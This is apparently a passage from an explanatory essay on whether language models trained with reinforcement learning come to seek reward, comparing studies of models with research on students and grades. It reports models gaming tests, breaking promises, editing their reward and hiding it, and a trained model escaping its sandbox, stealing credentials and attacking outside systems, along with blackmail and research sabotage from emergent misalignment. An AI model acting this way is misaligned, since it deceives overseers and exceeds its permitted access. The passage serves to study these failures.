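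Code style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. A supervisor then made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
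|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

Log-odds help because percentages have limited room to move near 0 and 100. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are ln(0.87 / 0.13) = 1.90 in one condition and ln(0.09 / 0.91) = −2.31 in the other, a gap of 4.21. For the early checkpoint, they are −0.41 and −1.15, a gap of 0.75. Believing that the grader rewarded completion therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later on.

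The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it much more dishonest. It broke promises about as often after learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, but rarely did so after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalls the leadership's rule, reasons that the grader's tests will fail if it stops, makes the promise and then uses the tool.

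The early checkpoint broke the promise less often than before in both conditions, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. This makes the individual rates hard to interpret, but the two copies can still be compared. A second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

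### How far the result extends

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. This training raised the average grader gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The researchers had not created either cheating model, and their documents didn't mention editing tests, so this is fairly good evidence that learning to cheat can make a model more responsive to graders in general. This result conflicts somewhat with the limited transfer in the four games. The effect may depend on the model, and Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi did. Kimi may also have been less likely to treat the fictional OpenAI grader as its own, since OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b but not Kimi.

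In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. This null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. But their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single RL run, so the failed replication is a reason to doubt how general the effect is.

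Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. This suggests the model was using that representation to score well, though it may have been working out what the task required.

We also can't infer from the o3 results how often models act this way in ordinary use. The public version of o3 had safety training, most of the test tasks were short programming problems, and the researchers chose situations where the grader's wishes conflicted with someone else's. Results may differ on long projects, partly because models don't always recall the implanted beliefs in complicated settings.

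### Whether the verdict is an end in itself

The method also doesn't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights, since it would follow the grader in either case.

OpenAI's *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* looked at reward-seeking in a much simpler setting, where the model is asked to do one thing and a hint suggests that something else will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the public version of o3. It increasingly followed hints that mentioned a "score" or "grade," but not hints that mentioned a "cost" or "loss." It sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it.

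The checkpoint also sometimes followed the hint when the prompt warned that a person would read its reasoning. One commenter on the post took such open misbehavior as a sign that the model wanted immediate reward, because a model with long-term plans would avoid exposing itself. One of the researchers disagreed, replying that the model often persuaded itself that the threat of review was a bluff, and that a model with long-term plans might correctly guess that developers wouldn't do much about a trick in a toy problem.

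A more direct test would be to give a model real control over its own reward in an isolated computer system and truthfully tell it that it has this control. Mallen expects a model that wants reward on the current task to set the reward to the maximum, even if this means the developers never release the model, and a model that wants influence later to leave the reward alone. The test works only if the model believes what it is told, and the late o3 checkpoint seems to have doubted almost everything.

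The clearest case of a model that may pursue reward for its own sake is one that Anthropic created on purpose. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model in 80 RL environments, which give a model tasks and score its work. The researchers knew that the model could cheat in these environments. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of the restricted system it was running in, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies' computers to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, which is harder to reconcile with Turner's view than ordinary cheating is.

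Yet the same model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. A model that wanted reward only as a means to some long-term aim would have had reason to do some of these things, though it might have hidden them.

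## How far the comparison between students and models holds

AI researchers often use examples from schools to explain how models can go wrong when they learn from scores. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) opens with teachers who focus on exam preparation and neglect a broader education, and scientists who publish many weak papers to advance their careers. Both are analogies for specification gaming, in which a model does what its training literally rewards but not what its developers intended.

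Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work, and then gave it access to a version of its own code. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. That count is higher than the 8 in 33,000 that Turner cited, but still very low. A model without this training never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. The school examples help explain why incentives can backfire, but the experiment doesn't depend on any likeness between students and models.

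### A wish for good grades, built in on purpose

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* relies on the comparison more heavily. Developers can't find every flaw in their scoring, so training will sometimes reward cheating. Redwood proposes that developers choose in advance which motive the cheating strengthens. This "spillway" motive would be a wish to score well on the current task. Training could then strengthen that wish where it might otherwise have produced something worse, such as a drive for long-term power. After training, developers would tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does. The wish would then stop affecting its behavior, and its other motives would guide it instead.

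Suppose the model can't get a script to pass its tests. During training, it would make the program exit before the tests run, to get the score. In later use, it would reason that it has full marks anyway, so it would keep trying to fix the script and say so if it failed.

Redwood compares a score that isn't stored anywhere to a grade, because wanting such a score may seem strange. If a teacher records a student's grade too low by mistake, the student may still take pride in having done what the teacher was looking for.

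That student doesn't fit this plan well. She wants to meet the teacher's standard, and she couldn't learn from a guaranteed A whether she had. Redwood wants a model that cares about whatever scoring rule currently applies, even one that gives everything full marks. Students who would accept an A for a class that never meets are a closer match, and they would do no work for the grade.

Medical students also cut back on practice questions once they expected to pass a pass/fail exam. A model guaranteed full marks might likewise stop trying, a drawback that Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* acknowledges. The plan works only if other motives, such as wanting to help the user, survive training. Redwood isn't sure they will, because wanting a high score is enough to produce the behavior that training rewards.

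The model also has to believe the promise, which seems unlikely for one as suspicious as the late o3 checkpoint. A promise of full marks won't help if the model cheats out of habit, without thinking about its score. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports that the method can reduce cheating after training, even when the training rewarded cheating, but these results are preliminary.

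### Whether easier tasks would help

A child who finds school easy can get good marks without thinking about them much, which leaves her free to develop other interests. Some people suspect that models cheat because developers train them at the limit of their ability, where they have no capacity to spare for anything except the score. One suggestion is to train them on tasks they solve about once in four attempts rather than once in 64.

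Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that moderately difficult tasks were the most resistant to reward hacking. When tasks became too hard, hacking was the main way left for the model to improve its score. Similarly, students who feel able to do their work cheat less. But being good at schoolwork doesn't fully protect students from the effects of grades. High achievers in Butler's 1988 experiment also lost interest, and the Swiss students worried about their grades regardless of how good they thought they were at English.

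Easier tasks may also teach the model less. If it gets full marks on every attempt, each reward equals the average, so R − b is zero and the attempts don't change its weights.

### Why human examples can mislead

In 1902, the government in Hanoi paid people for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and some began farming rats. AI researchers use this story to illustrate reward hacking, but the rat farmers already wanted money, whereas a model doesn't start out wanting reward. Most school examples have the same limitation, since a student who drops a hard course to protect her grade average usually already wants a university place. These examples show people pursuing a score to get something else they want, rather than coming to want the score itself.

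People can also use human examples to argue that models won't pursue reward, as Turner does when he compares training with evolution. Critics reply that people don't learn from reward alone, so human goals may be poor evidence about a system that does. Language models aren't trained by reward alone either, because they learn much of what they know by predicting text before RL begins.

Models also lack students' usual reason for wanting grades. An A can help a student get into medical school, but a high reward brings a model no comparable benefit. A model could still pursue reward as a means to something else, for example if it was trying to preserve its goals and predicted that low scores would change them. But that would require goals that extend beyond the task and considerable knowledge of its training. The finding that students mostly want grades for what they bring is therefore little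 help in explaining why a model would pursue reward.

Scores also affect students and models differently. A student has to see a mark before it can influence her, and she can dismiss it as unfair, as Leila could with her 62. Training changes a model's weights directly, even if the score never appears in the model's input. A model can also go through far more graded attempts in training than any student will face. Models sometimes have access to the code that computes their score, whereas students can rarely alter the school's records.

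### Models that have read about grading

A six-year-old has to discover what teachers reward, whereas a model has read about exams, graders and reinforcement learning before its first graded task. It may also have read papers about how researchers test AI models.

Psychologists have a similar problem with volunteers who guess what an experiment is about. Suppose a volunteer in a study of generosity notices that the researcher writes something down whenever he shares. He may share more because he thinks she wants that result. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics.

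The same thing could happen in training if a model recognizes a task as a test and uses what it has read to infer what the grader probably wants. Answers based on this reasoning tend to score well when the grader rewards something slightly different from the task, so RL would strengthen the reasoning. The model doesn't need to want reward at any stage. This may explain how a model could start thinking about graders, and it is compatible with Turner's view that reward won't usually become the model's goal.

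Apollo Research and OpenAI have evidence that fits this account. An experimental OpenAI model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0% of its transcripts early in RL training and 20.6% late in training. It sometimes tried to recall similar tests and looked for files with names like "grader." But the model could have done this to pursue some other goal. If demand characteristics are the explanation, it should think much less about graders when it has good reason to believe that nobody is evaluating it, whereas a model with a hidden long-term goal would still have that goal.

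Similarities between models and people are hard to interpret. A model may behave like an anxious student because training has affected it much as grading affects students, or because its training data contains many descriptions of anxious students.

### What the human findings predict

The human research suggests several predictions about models, which researchers have tested to very different degrees:

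| Finding in people | Prediction for a model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interest falls after a reward ends | It chooses a task less once the reward stops | No known test |
| A reward's effect depends on what it means to the person | Cheating changes the model less if the instructions allow it | Several experiments, mostly supportive |
| A measure replaces its goal | It treats passing the tests as doing the job | Examples in transcripts |
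| Effort moves to what is scored | Its work improves most where graders can check it | Many cases of cheating, impressions of ordinary work |
| Pressure moves when a grade disappears | It pursues another score harder | No known test |

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the first row. The researchers asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Promising $1,000 raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose the task. Telling models that their effort was pointless lowered the ratings and led to worse work, while encouragement did not consistently improve the work. But the researchers didn't take away a reward that a model had been getting, so their experiments can't show an undermining effect.

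A better test would be to train one copy of a model with rewards for solving puzzles and another without them, then let both choose what to do. The nursery-school experiment suggests that the rewarded copy would choose puzzles less often. The policy-gradient rule suggests that it would choose them more often, since rewarded behavior becomes more likely and nothing reverses the change when the rewards stop. If the rewarded copy did choose puzzles less often, this would be good evidence that something besides simple reinforcement was affecting its choices.

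Models show some signs of surrogation, or mistaking a measure for its goal. Redwood notes that they sometimes rationalize cheating as what the user wanted. But in other transcripts the model recognizes the conflict between measure and goal, as when o3 recalled a rule about honesty and then broke it. To tell these cases apart, researchers could guarantee a model full marks and, if it still aimed to pass the tests, show it how the tests missed what the user wanted. A model that had confused passing the tests with doing what the user wanted should then stop aiming to pass them.

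### Work that looks better than it is

The prediction about effort has more support. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially when the work is hard to check. This is an impression from using the models, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it matches the multitask model's prediction for workers.

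The reasons are different, though. Rosa, the mechanic, neglects repairs because her time is limited. A model may neglect whatever the grader misses because training doesn't reinforce it, even if doing it well would take no extra effort. Rosa also goes back to her repairs when the bonus ends, while a model keeps the habits it learned until further training changes them.

Researchers who study human feedback use "overjustification" for one version of this problem, but in psychology the word refers to a loss of interest that occurs when people conclude they acted for a reward. Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and their colleagues use it for a model that spends too much effort showing that it is doing well. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons compares this to a child who is cleaning the house. The child might keep walking through the living room with a broom so that his parents see him working,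 which slows the cleaning and blocks their view of the television.

In their definition, a model overjustifies if people underestimate its work less than they would under the best possible behavior, but it does the real task less well. Suppose ideal cleaning is worth 10 to the parents, but they see so little of it that they value it at 7. Carrying the broom past them lowers the real value to 9 and raises their estimate to 9, so a child rewarded according to their estimate would carry the broom.

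Lang and colleagues also define deceptive inflation as behavior that makes people overestimate the work, such as sweeping dirt under the couch. They proved that if training produces the behavior people estimate to be best, and it isn't truly the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. People's estimate equals the real value plus any overestimate minus any underestimate, so if the real value falls and the estimate doesn't, people must be overestimating more or underestimating less.

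Filan points out that overjustification can be useful because it keeps people informed about what an AI system is doing. Similarly, a teacher who asks students to discuss their essays gives up some writing time to find out whether they understand what they wrote.

### If developers remove a score

When Step 1 became pass/fail, applicants competed in other ways because residency programs still had to choose among them. A model faces no such competition. If developers stop rewarding polite phrasing, for example, the pressure toward it disappears unless another score rewards it.

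But removing a score could change which behavior training favors. If developers fix a loophole in their tests and the task remains too hard, any other loophole becomes the easiest way to score well. Similarly, a model penalized for openly reasoning about its grader might learn to do the same reasoning without writing it down. This is closer to a student finding a new way to cheat than to an applicant padding her list of publications.

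### When the instructions allow cheating

In the nursery-school experiment, children lost interest in drawing only if they had drawn to get the certificate. The reason for doing something can matter for models too. A student who looks for flaws in the exam software is helping the school if her teacher asked her to, but cheating if she does it in secret. Researchers have tested whether a similar difference in instructions changes what a model learns from cheating.

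Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, write that these models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread of misconduct emergent misalignment. The most reliable remedy Anthropic tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated, but it mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

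Jose and Stastny repeated this with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at ways to do so. In some runs, they also told it that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior in this case." They then tested whether the models would, for example, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

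Models that learned to cheat without permission had misconduct scores (higher is worse) between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Models that cheated with permission scored lower, close to models that had never learned to cheat. The models with permission still learned to cheat, so permission didn't lower the scores simply by preventing cheating.

An instruction may not need to give permission to reduce emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on flawed code, cheating and unpopular tastes in art, all of which can cause emergent misalignment. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced it in every case, although the instruction doesn't permit anything. They suggest that the instruction accounts for the bad intent implied by the training examples, so the model doesn't need to change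 its general character to fit them.

A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a problem and gives the cheating one with probability p. If training increases the log-probability of that answer, the size of the update is proportional to 1 − p. An ordinary prompt might make p 0.05, so 1 − p is 0.95. A prompt that asks for cheating might make p 0.90, so 1 − p is only 0.10 and training changes the model much less.

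Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. In four settings, instructions that produced the bad behavior more strongly before training tended to protect against it better afterward (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). But the wording can matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced its tendency to agree with wrong answers, while "respond as if" was much less effective.

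A commenter on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, who says they worked on the project, gives a related explanation. The instruction makes the model behave worse than the behavior shown in the training examples, so training on them no longer pushes it toward the character of a cheat.

The parallel with overjustification in the psychological sense is only an inference. A child who draws for a certificate has a reason to draw other than liking it, just as a model that cheats on instruction has a reason to cheat other than bad character. In both cases, the behavior may have less influence on what they do once that reason is gone. But the "evil assistant" prompt still works, even though it attributes the cheating to the model's character rather than its circumstances. These experiments also don't show that the model draws any conclusion about itself, as the child does according to the theory.

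### How far permission carries

Permission to cheat worked much less well as a general belief taught to the model before it cheated. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model defended this view even in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of models that had never read the documents.

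In a separate test, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. Models that learned to cheat after reading these documents became more likely to reason that way. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link a model learns from human writing between cheating and other bad behavior. They tested only one model, and more documents might have worked better.

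Results for inoculation prompting also vary. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time when the prompt described a loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed that description. But Redwood notes that Anthropic's models still cheated after training with inoculation prompts and showed some wider misconduct. When Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's study with open models, prompts that asked for cheating produced the highest average rate of misconduct, but most of the rates were too low and uncertain to support firm conclusions. Even without inoculation, cheating doesn't always lead to wider misconduct, as the title of *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* indicates.

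Inoculation can also hide misconduct instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. Similarly, a model that had learned to write insecure code for supposedly educational purposes seemed safe until a prompt mentioned education in a similar way.

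This is a serious problem for anyone who tests models only with ordinary questions. It may be smaller in real RL, where models usually learn from answers they wrote themselves, often with written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that each of these features generally reduced the hidden misconduct, but neither eliminated it.
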